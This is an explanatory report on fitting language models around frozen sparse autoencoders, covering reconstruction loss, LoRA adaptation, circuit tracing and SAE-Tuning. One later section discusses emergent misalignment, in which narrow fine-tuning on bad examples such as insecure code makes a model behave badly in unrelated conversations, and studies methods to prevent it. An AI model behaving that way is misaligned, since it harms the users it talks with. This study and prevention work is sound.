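# Fine-tuning a language model around a fixed sparse autoencoder: reconstruction fidelity and interpretability

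## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does a model lose when one is inserted?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a vector of activations from a larger network, represents it with a few dozen active units out of many thousands, and reconstructs the vector from those units. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute, train SAEs mostly on language models. Many of the units respond to something a person can name, such as apostrophes or Chinese text. But the reconstruction never quite matches the original vector, and a language model that runs on the reconstruction predicts text less well. One remedy, which Chen, Engels and Tegmark proposed in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is to keep the SAE fixed and fine-tune the language model around it. How much performance the model loses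 depends on how the SAE works and how one measures the loss.

### The residual stream and its neurons

The language models in this report are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token at every position. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, the vector has 4096 entries, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's account of the sparse autoencoders it trained on its own models. If $x_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, and $h_i$ is everything that layer does, including the addition, then $x_i = h_i(x_{i-1})$.

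The simplest way to look for meaning in such a vector is to take one entry, or neuron, at a time and collect the texts that make it large. This mostly works poorly because neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that the same neuron takes large values in several unrelated contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a proposed cause called superposition. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and the superposition hypothesis is that models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions. A space of 4096 dimensions has room for only 4096 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features have to lie along directions that overlap with others. Overlapping features interfere with each other, and this interference is tolerable only if most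 features are absent most of the time, because then two overlapping features seldom occur together.

We also have little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with neurons, because layers read the stream through weight matrices that mix all its entries. Layers can use a feature spread across the whole vector as easily as one stored in a single entry.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, we can search for a large set of directions such that every activation is approximately a sum of just a few of them. An SAE is trained to find such a set. Cunningham and colleagues studied two small models and found one direction that was active mostly on apostrophes. Subtracting it from the residual stream mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected, since "s" often follows an apostrophe. The neuron that best tracked apostrophes also carried other information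 at different levels of activation.

### How an SAE encodes and decodes

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ entries, and let the SAE have $m$ hidden units, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The SAE first encodes $x$ and then decodes the result:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each hidden unit is called a *latent*. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, which is used to compute that latent's score. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero, and the resulting entries of $z$ are the latents' activations. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned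 offsets. A latent may not match a feature of the model, and it is often unknown whether a given one does.

L0 is the average number of non-zero entries in $z$ per token. A lower L0 means a sparser code. The Qwen3-8B SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* have about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 50 or 100, so more than 99.8 percent of the latents are off at any token.

Training asks for two things at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

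The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises codes that are less sparse. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. For a given kind of SAE and a given number of latents, making the code sparser usually makes the reconstruction worse, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues point out in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). Much of the work on SAE design has aimed to improve this tradeoff.

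Early SAEs used the ReLU function for $\sigma$, which replaces negative scores with zero, and took the sum of the activations as the penalty (an L1 penalty). This penalty makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose one latent with a direction of length 1 should have activation 3, and $\lambda = 1$. Training minimises $(3 - z)^2 + z$, which has its minimum at $z = 2.5$. The reconstruction is therefore off by 0.5, even though the SAE picked the right latent. A penalty on L0 would be the same for an activation of 2.5 as for one of 3, so it would not shrink the activation.

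### TopK and JumpReLU

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores for each token and zeroes the rest:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

L0 is then simply $k$, which the researcher chooses in advance. (Their version leaves out $b_{\text{enc}}$; Chen and colleagues include it.)

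As a small example, suppose the activation is $x = (3, 1)$ and three latents have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The offsets are zero, and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with $x$. The scores are 3, 1 and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. With $k = 1$, the autoencoder keeps only the first latent, which has the highest score. The reconstruction is therefore $(3, 0)$, and the squared error is $0^2 + 1^2 = 1$.

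Setting $k = 2$ makes this encoder's reconstruction worse, even though it keeps more latents. The first and third latents score highest, and their sum is $3(1, 0) + 2.6(0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 2.08)$, which raises the squared error to 3.6. The error rises because the two directions overlap and plain dot products count the shared part twice. A trained encoder can use its own weights and offsets to correct for this. In the toy case, an offset of $-2$ on the third latent lowers its score to 0.6, so TopK keeps the first and second latents instead, and $3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1)$ gives back $(3, 1)$ exactly. A real SAE packs tens of thousands of directions into a few thousand dimensions, where no correction this simple is available.

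A TopK SAE spends the same number of latents on every token, however simple or complicated the activation. The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues lets the number vary. Each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta > 0$, and

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(s) = s \cdot H(s - \theta),$$

where $s$ is the latent's score and $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Below the threshold the latent is off; above it the score passes through unchanged. Take the same three latents, again without offsets, with thresholds 0.5, 0.5 and 2.8. On $(3, 1)$ the first two latents switch on and the reconstruction is exact. On $(3, 0.2)$ the scores are 3, 0.2 and 1.96, so only the first switches on, with a squared error of 0.04. Over the two tokens L0 is 1.5.

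The threshold also handles false positives better than ReLU does. A latent's score is often small but positive when its feature is absent, and ReLU lets these scores through. Lowering the offset suppresses them but also lowers the true activations, whereas a threshold removes them and leaves the true activations unchanged. However, the threshold is difficult to train. Moving it slightly changes nothing unless some score happens to cross it, so the loss is flat almost everywhere and ordinary gradients are zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an artificial derivative that is non-zero in a narrow window around the threshold, and show that over a batch this estimates the true gradient of the average loss. That let them train directly on squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active latents.

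On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity, and often slightly better. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports mixed results on whether JumpReLU preserves the model's predictions better than BatchTopK, a TopK variant that picks the largest scores across a batch of tokens.

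### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

To insert an SAE after layer $\ell$, one runs the model as usual up to that layer, passes $x_\ell$ through the SAE, and feeds the output $\hat{x}_\ell$ to the next layer in place of $x_\ell$. The remaining layers run as usual, with $\hat{x}_i = h_i(\hat{x}_{i-1})$ for every $i > \ell$, so their outputs and the model's predictions depend only on the latents.

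What drops out is the error vector $e = x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell$. Its length does not settle how much harm the loss of it does. The later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others, so a short error along a sensitive direction can do more damage than a longer one elsewhere. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, have a telling result here. They trained SAEs on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and compared a target L0 of 80 with one of 160. The share of the activations' variance that the SAEs captured hardly moved, while the model's predictions generally improved. (End-to-end SAEs take the hint and train on the model's output.)

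Lamsiyah and colleagues point out a problem with experiments that edit a latent to see what it does. If the researcher also replaces $x_\ell$ with its reconstruction, the measured effect combines the edit with the loss of $e$. Adding $e$ back isolates the effect of the edit, but it also lets through a part of the activation that no latent accounts for.

### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and the loss gap

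The standard measure of a language model's predictions is cross-entropy loss. At each position one takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next, computes $-\ln p$, and averages over many tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The *loss gap* is the model's loss with the SAE inserted minus its loss without it:

$$\text{loss gap} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{BASE}}.$$

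Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.50, which is a loss of 0.693 nats. With the SAE inserted, the probability falls to 0.40 and the loss rises to 0.916, a gap of 0.223 nats. If a repair raises the probability to 0.45, the loss is 0.799 and the remaining gap is 0.105, so the repair has closed 53 percent of the gap. Recovering half of the lost probability closes slightly more than half of the gap because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability.

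Cross-entropy looks only at the token that came next. KL divergence compares the two predictions in full. For the original distribution $P$ and the distribution $Q$ with the SAE inserted,

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree on every token and positive otherwise. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens, where the original model assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model with the SAE assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token is the correct one, the loss gap is exactly zero. The KL divergence is 0.041 nats, since the SAE has swapped the two runners-up. A loss gap can even be negative, when the altered model happens to predict the text better than the original did. A KL divergence can't, which makes it the better test of whether the model still behaves the same way.

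### How large is the gap?

A loss in nats is hard to judge on its own, so Gao and colleagues suggested converting it into pretraining compute. Language models improve predictably with more pretraining compute, so one can estimate how much would produce a model with about the same loss. The group trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and inserted it five sixths of the way through the network. The resulting loss was that of a model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The figure dates from 2024, and GPT-4 has long been superseded, but papers still quote it to show how much inserting an SAE degrades a model.

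A loss increase sounds worse when expressed as an equivalent cut in training compute than in nats, because loss falls slowly with compute. Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls as compute to the power $-0.05$. Cutting compute to a tenth then raises the loss by about 12 percent, which for a model at 2 nats is 0.24 nats, close to the example above. The compute scale is probably the better one, because a developer needs a lot of compute to lower the loss by the last quarter of a nat.

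Many papers report a different score, the fraction of loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{BASE}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ZERO}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{BASE}}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ZERO}}$ is the loss after *zero-ablation*, that is, after setting the whole activation to zero. Gao and colleagues reject this, and their reason is a good one. Zeroing the residual stream wipes out nearly everything the model has computed up to that point and sends the loss very high. Against such a baseline even a poor reconstruction looks excellent. Their GPT-4 SAE, the one worth a tenth of the compute, recovers 98.2 percent. Or take the earlier example and suppose that zero-ablation adds 10 nats. The SAE with a gap of 0.223 nats scores 97.8 percent, and after a repair that closes more than half of the gap it scores 98.9. Everything of interest happens in the last two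 points.

The objection applies to much newer work. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered of 0.968 to 0.989 for BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B, at an L0 of 63 to 87. When the training data was chosen randomly, using a hundredth as much lowered the score only from 0.989 to 0.984. The extra data may have hardly mattered, or it may have improved the SAEs in ways the score can't detect. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of SAEs on a model that handles images and text, gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. Loss recovered looked competitive with that of SAEs on text-only models, but with the reconstruction in place at every token, accuracy on questions about images fell almost to chance and the answers became incoherent. The paper suggests this happened because the SAEs had trained mainly on image captions, while the test used multiple-choice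 questions.

For the large public suites of SAEs, the loss gap is a better guide. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) measured the gap on about two million tokens and found that it shrinks with a higher L0 and with more latents. The gap was consistently larger for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on the outputs of attention or the MLP (the block that processes each position separately). This makes sense, since the residual stream carries the combined outputs of these components.

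He and colleagues found a different order in Qwen3, where SAEs on the attention outputs did the most damage. This may be partly because the two suites read attention at slightly different points, one before its final matrix and the other after. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, residual-stream SAEs on the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance, those on layers 2 to 4 (counting from 0) did markedly worse, and performance gradually recovered in later layers. So no single loss gap describes a suite, let alone SAEs in general. *Qwen-Scope* reports no loss gap in its account of training.

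For the first Gemma Scope suite, from 2024, inserting a single SAE raised the loss by an estimated 0.01 to 0.4 nats before fine-tuning. This range is calculated from the gaps that Chen and colleagues report after fine-tuning and the fraction they say they closed. With five SAEs inserted at different depths of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose to almost 10 nats, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. Each SAE after the first receives activations that earlier reconstructions have already distorted.

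*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a negative loss gap for its own method, meaning that inserting the SAE lowers the model's loss. It reports a fraction recovered of 1.03 at $k = 64$ and describes the effect as new to SAE research. The method selects which layer to reconstruct, and that choice could leak information about the correct token. The paper reports that the gap stays negative, at $-0.206$, when the selection relies on the model's own top prediction. This result deserves caution until someone else reproduces it. Even if it is reproduced, a drop of a fifth of a nat means the model's predictions have changed, so the result would be poor evidence that the SAE is faithful to the original model.

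### Low-rank adaptation

Closing the gap from the model's side means changing the model's weights, and a language model has billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), makes this cheap. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction built from two thin matrices:

$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0 x + A B x.$$

If $W_0$ has $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, then $A$ is $d_1 \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times d_2$, where the rank $r$ is small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The correction $AB$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and then builds its output from $r$ directions. This limits the change to any one matrix, but the changes add up across many matrices. Implementations usually start either $A$ or $B$ at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Adding $AB$ to $W_0$ after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original.

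The matrix that computes attention queries in one layer of Qwen3-8B is 4096 by 4096 and holds 16,777,216 weights. A LoRA correction of rank $r$ has $r(d_1 + d_2)$ parameters. At rank 64, which Chen and colleagues used in some of their experiments, that is $64 \times 8192 = 524{,}288$, or 3.1 percent of the full matrix. At rank 8 it is 65,536, or 0.4 percent. Training also takes less memory. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the usual optimisers keep a running average of the gradient and another of its square for every weight in training, which makes about three numbers per weight, including the weight itself. Full fine-tuning of this matrix would need about 50 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 64 would need about 1.6 million plus the frozen weights.

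## Why train a language model with a frozen autoencoder inside it?

Fine-tuning a language model around an SAE takes little compute with LoRA, but the SAE was meant to describe the model as it stood, so researchers need a reason to change the model. Some want to repair the damage caused by inserting the SAE, so that they can trace a computation through latents alone. Others use the SAE to teach the model a skill, or to stop it from learning something undesirable during training.

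### Repairing the model for circuit analysis

A circuit is a part of a model's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits made of latents in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer.

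Inserting an SAE normally drops the error vector $e = x - \hat{x}$, but Marks and colleagues keep it in the computation as an *error node*, alongside the latents. In the earlier example, where a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ turned $(3, 1)$ into $(3, 0)$, the error node would hold $(0, 1)$. With error nodes, inserting the SAE does not change the model's output.

Each node then gets a score for its indirect effect, which is how much the output would change if that node alone took the value it has on a different input. Suppose the model reads "The teacher", and let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The comparison input is "The teachers". For a node $a$,

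$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(\text{teacher} \mid a := a_{\text{teachers}}\big) - m(\text{teacher}).$$

If switching on a latent for plural nouns raises $m$ from $-2$ to $-0.5$, its indirect effect is 1.5, and it probably belongs in the circuit. Measuring every node this way would take far too many runs. A standard shortcut multiplies the gradient of $m$ at each node by the change in that node's value. This estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Marks and colleagues used a slower but more accurate variant that averages the gradient over ten intermediate points.

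Error nodes get scores in the same way as latents, but nobody can interpret them. A latent is a single number along a fixed direction, so a researcher can collect the texts that activate it. An error node is a full vector whose direction changes from token to token. When a circuit runs through one, we can tell that something at that layer mattered, but not what.

The errors in Pythia-70M made up only 1 to 15 percent of the activations' variance, but removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped any circuit's performance. Removing them from the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. With all error nodes in place, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, whereas circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison favors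 the latents, since one error node contains as much information as a whole activation. They also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better. This informal observation is the main reason to expect clearer circuits from a smaller loss gap.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further and tried to replace part of the model's computation. They used transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the activation it reads, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these latents for every MLP, while leaving attention unchanged, gives what they call a *replacement model*.

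For an 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original model was right but gave the correct token a probability below 80 percent, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher. Still, a replacement that differs from the original on half of non-trivial predictions is a poor guide to what the original does. Errors compound from layer to layer, as they do when several SAEs are used at once.

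To study a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the reconstruction error back at every layer and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original model's exactly. But the nodes that represent the error have no incoming connections in the resulting graph, so any path traced back to one ends there. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* also includes error nodes in its graphs.

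Fine-tuning the model around its SAEs can reduce what the error nodes carry, or allow them to be left out. Chen and colleagues argue that error terms make circuits less interpretable, and they adapted a model to several SAEs at once to make it possible to follow dependencies from latent to latent. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, adjusts the SAE instead, but similarly argues that closing the loss gap reduces the error nodes' influence on the output and so lowers the risk that a circuit misses something critical.

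One reason to fine-tune the language model instead of training a better SAE is that training SAEs takes a lot of compute. Marks and colleagues name SAE training as the main bottleneck in applying their method to larger models, and Ameisen and colleagues justify the compute used to train a transcoder by reusing the transcoder in many later analyses. Replacing an existing SAE wastes the compute used to train it.

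The other reason to freeze the SAE is to reuse the labels people have already given its latents. For one small classifier, Marks and colleagues interpreted 67 latents by hand, looking at the texts that activated each latent most strongly and at the tokens whose probability changed when they removed it. A newly trained SAE has new latents, so much of this work would have to be redone. Freezing the SAE keeps each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction unchanged, but the old labels may not still hold, because the model around the SAE could come to use those directions differently.

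### Teaching a model to reason: Resa

In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) also trained a model with a frozen autoencoder inside it, but their goal was to transfer reasoning ability from one model to another without reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding correct final answers and can take a lot of compute. Their procedure, SAE-Tuning, needs a source model and a target model of the same architecture and size.

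The method begins by training an SAE on the source model's activations on questions with verified answers. The default is a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and $k = 32$, attached to the MLP output at the twelfth of 28 layers. The text contains no worked solutions. A template puts only the answer between the markers that normally open and close the model's reasoning, in the hope that the markers activate latents involved in reasoning.

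Wang and colleagues then freeze the SAE, insert it into the target model and train rank-32 LoRA adapters in the target, usually on the same question-answer pairs. The loss is the KL divergence between the target's next-token predictions with and without the SAE, which Chen and colleagues also minimise. After training, they remove the SAE and keep the adapters.

The target was R1-Distill, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that already reasons step by step. The RL-trained baselines, called Tina, start from the same model. The table gives average scores on six mathematics and science benchmarks for runs on one dataset, STILL.

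| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill, no further training | 41.18 |
| Tina, trained with RL | 48.16 |
| SAE-Tuning, SAE fine-tuned on Tina | 47.28 |
| SAE-Tuning, new SAE trained on R1-Distill itself | 48.06 |
| SAE-Tuning, existing general-purpose SAE | 44.99 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, no SAE | 39.00 |

Wang and colleagues correctly say that SAE-Tuning retains over 97 percent of the RL-trained model's reasoning performance (47.28 is 98.2 percent of 48.16), but R1-Distill already reaches 85.5 percent before any tuning. The percentage has the same weakness as the fraction of loss recovered, because both are measured from a zero that no sensible model would score. A fairer measure is the share of RL's improvement that SAE-Tuning reproduces, which is 87 percent with the SAE fine-tuned on Tina and 99 percent with the SAE trained on R1-Distill itself.

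Even these figures are less reliable than they look. One of the six benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer moves the overall average by more than half a point. The reported scores also come from each run's best checkpoint. In a run on a second dataset, DeepScaleR, ten checkpoints scored between 40.87 and 48.95, with a mean of 44.6, and the paper's main table reports the 48.95. The Tina scores also come from best checkpoints, so that comparison is reasonably fair. But the untuned model had only one score, so the gain over it is probably smaller than it looks.

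Wang and colleagues claim to cut training cost more than 2,000-fold, to about one dollar, and training time more than 450-fold, to about 20 minutes, including the time and money spent training the SAE. In their blog post, they compare this with more than 2,000 dollars and days of RL. The saving requires a source model that has had no RL itself, so the claim depends on the runs where R1-Distill was its own source. The Tina models also used LoRA, so the RL run that cost thousands of dollars is probably not the baseline for the 97 percent figure.

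Wang and colleagues ran a control without an SAE, shown in the last row of the table. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers scored 39.00, below the untuned model. Since the same data improved the model when an SAE was used, they conclude that the SAE is the critical ingredient. But the two runs also differ in their loss. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give the answer as soon as its reasoning opens, with no working, which could well make it worse at reasoning. The KL loss only compares two sets of predictions on the text of the answers, and never uses the answers as targets.

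Removing the SAE from the KL version would not give a proper control either, because the two sets of predictions would start out identical, leaving nothing to learn. A proper control would replace the SAE with something that disturbs the model equally but carries no information about reasoning, such as random noise of the same size.

The other results suggest that this control matters. An existing SAE, trained on general text and not on the question-answer data, still produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 6.1 for the SAE fine-tuned on Tina. When R1-Distill was its own source, there was no stronger model to learn from, yet the score was even higher. Wang and colleagues infer that the ability was already latent in R1-Distill and that the SAE elicited it. They may be right, but a simpler explanation could also account for these results: a model benefits from learning to compensate for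 a disturbance, whatever the disturbance contains.

Their attempt to link scores to particular latents is inconclusive. They defined "reasoning features" as latents active at the two reasoning markers and nowhere else in a prompt, then repeated SAE-Tuning at 26 different layers. The best score (49.42) came from a layer with no such latents, and the layer with the most, five, scored 47.66. They argue instead that the counts and the scores have similar distributions across layers, with entropies of 3.194 and 3.202. But a perfectly even distribution over 26 layers has an entropy of $\ln 26 = 3.26$, so both distributions are nearly flat and would look alike whether or not they were related.

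SAE-Tuning seems to raise this model's scores cheaply, but the evidence that it works by transferring interpretable reasoning features is weak.

### Limiting what training can use

An SAE can also help keep something out of a model. In an early demonstration, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9 percent of the time and their gender 87.4 percent of the time.

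Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 latents in this classifier's circuit irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. Accuracy on the profession rose to 88.5 percent, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0 percent, close to chance. They then trained the classifier further on the same biased data with the 55 latents still off, and accuracy rose to 93.1 percent, about the same as the 93.0 percent for a classifier trained on balanced data. Using gender still helped on the biased data, but the latents that carried most of that information were no longer available. The same approach failed with neurons, because hardly any were interpretable enough to judge.

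Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this to the fine-tuning of whole language models. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, describes the design. One first fine-tunes the model in the usual way and records how its residual-stream activations change. From these changes one extracts candidate directions, either as principal components (the directions along which the changes vary most) or as SAE latents, and a person picks out those that represent the undesired concept. Then one fine-tunes the original model again with these directions removed from the residual stream throughout. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the removal is

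$$x \;\to\; x - V V^{\top} x.$$

Suppose the activation is $x = (3, 1)$ and we remove its component along a single direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is 2.6, so the activation becomes $(3, 1) - 2.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, -1.08)$, which has no component along that direction. Anything the model adds along that direction is removed before it reaches the next layer, so relying on it can't lower the loss, and training has to fit the data some other way. Here the SAE supplies the directions, and its reconstruction need not pass through the model.

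The directions to remove need to be chosen carefully. If the fine-tuning data teaches both a wanted skill and an unwanted trait, some of the leading components will express the skill, as *Inoculation Adapters* points out. Removing them would make the skill harder to learn. Labelled latents should make it easier to tell the skill from the trait.

Much of the work on such methods concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the removal step with a subspace linked to this behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning produced broad misalignment in about 27.7 percent of cases (calculated from the paper's reported ratio). Removing a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers left the rate at 27.5 percent,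 while removing the chosen subspace prevented the broad misalignment. In a variant that first made the chosen subspace perpendicular to a direction for the model's assistant role, the rate was 0.0 percent and the mean alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Applying the same projection to the weight gradients instead of the activations changed nothing, so it matters that the direction is missing while the model computes. The paper acknowledges a gap in the random control. A random subspace may carry much less of the residual stream's activity than the chosen one, and removing *any* heavily used subspace might have had some effect. The paper also cites Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who found that misalignment fell in models of two other sizes. These results don't show whether SAE latents are a better source of directions than principal components.

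A gentler option is to leave the directions in place and penalise their use. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that grows when selected latents move in the direction associated with misalignment, which is up for some latents and down for others. Of the many settings tried, the one with the best trade-off constrained 42 latents. It cut misalignment by 95 percent relative to ordinary fine-tuning, while performance on the intended task rose by 25 percent. But as the number of constrained latents grew, the model usually learned less of the intended task.

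Other methods only read the latents of a frozen SAE during training and never feed its reconstruction to the next layer. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the latents to determine which tokens in a solution deserve credit during RL. *Steering-Conditioned LoRA via Sparse Autoencoders* (Ferreira, Silva and Galvão Filho) uses them to choose between LoRA adapters and set their rank.

### Is it still the same model?

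Changing the model is the goal in teaching and limiting, but a drawback in repair. Interpretability researchers normally study how a finished model works, and Karvonen objects that in many workflows they prefer to analyse the original, unmodified model. An auditor who wants to know whether a deployed model has some dangerous tendency may learn little from a clean circuit in an altered copy.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model will be unacceptable for some applications, but they argue that anyone who runs a model on SAE reconstructions is already using an altered, inferior model. Adaptation trains the model, with the SAE inserted, to match the original model's predictions, so the result is closer to the original than an unadapted model with the same SAE.

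This argument seems right for anyone who replaces activations with reconstructions. It doesn't apply to a researcher who only runs the encoder alongside the model to see which latents are active, because that leaves the model's computation unchanged. It is also less persuasive for circuit analysis with error nodes, where the output already matches the original model's but the error nodes leave an unexplained remainder. Fine-tuning reduces that remainder but changes the model the researcher set out to explain. Which problem is worse depends on how much of the circuit runs through the error nodes.

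The adapters learn to bring the model closer to the original in its output, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that even an exact match in outputs does not guarantee the same mechanism. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a toy model with a known multi-step computation. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the toy model's behaviour but represented it as a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. An adapted model might similarly recover the right prediction through a computation that the original never performs.

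Chen and colleagues have some evidence against this. They found that adaptation moves the activations in the layers after the SAE slightly closer to the original model's. But two models can have similar activations without sharing a circuit. The direct test would be to find a circuit in the adapted model, make the corresponding edits in the original and see whether they have the same effect. Chen and colleagues say they have not yet shown that their method helps find more faithful circuits, and leave this to future work.

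## How is a model fine-tuned around a frozen autoencoder?

Chen and colleagues insert an SAE after layer $\ell$ of a language model and add small LoRA corrections to the model's weights. They train the corrections so that the modified model's next-token predictions come close to the original model's predictions on the same text. The SAE and the original weights stay fixed. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* trains a LoRA adapter with the same kind of loss, but to match a different model, one already trained with RL.

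### One training step

Let $y$ be the original model's distribution over the next token, and $\hat{y}$ the distribution with the SAE and the adapters in place. In every layer that they adapt, Chen and colleagues give each weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks its own pair of thin matrices $A$ and $B$. One step looks like this:

```
tokens = next batch of text

# Target: adapters off, no SAE, no gradients
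p = softmax(original_model(tokens))

# Same weights, adapters on, frozen SAE after layer l
x = embed(tokens)
for i in 1..L:
    x = layer[i](x, adapters[i])   # empty if layer i is not adapted
    if i == l:
        x = SAE(x)
q = softmax(unembed(x))

loss = mean over positions of sum_t p[t] * (log p[t] - log q[t])
update the adapters' A and B to reduce loss
```

Both passes use the same underlying weights, so one copy of the model in memory is enough. Running the original model at each step is simpler than computing the targets in advance. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so storing a full distribution for each of 15 million positions would take almost 8 terabytes.

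As usual with LoRA, only one of $A$ and $B$ starts at zero. The gradient for each contains the other as a factor, so if both started at zero, neither would ever change.

### Which way round is the divergence?

KL divergence is not symmetric. Chen and colleagues write their objective as $\text{KL}(\hat{y}, y)$, with the adapted model first. Read in the usual way, this averages the log-ratio over the adapted model's predictions. But in PyTorch, a library widely used for this kind of training, the function `F.kl_div` takes the trained model's log-probabilities first and the target second, and it computes $\text{KL}(y \,\|\, \hat{y})$. In *ScopeSAE*, for example, the formula puts the original distribution first and the code beside it puts the original second, but both describe the same divergence. Chen and colleagues' formula may follow the function's argument order, so it doesn't settle on its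 own which divergence they computed.

The pseudocode above puts the original model first in the divergence, as *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does with its teacher. This order penalises the adapted model more for nearly ruling out a token that had a reasonable probability under the original. For example, if only two tokens are possible, and the original gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while the adapted model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.144 nats with the original first and 0.071 nats with the adapted model first.

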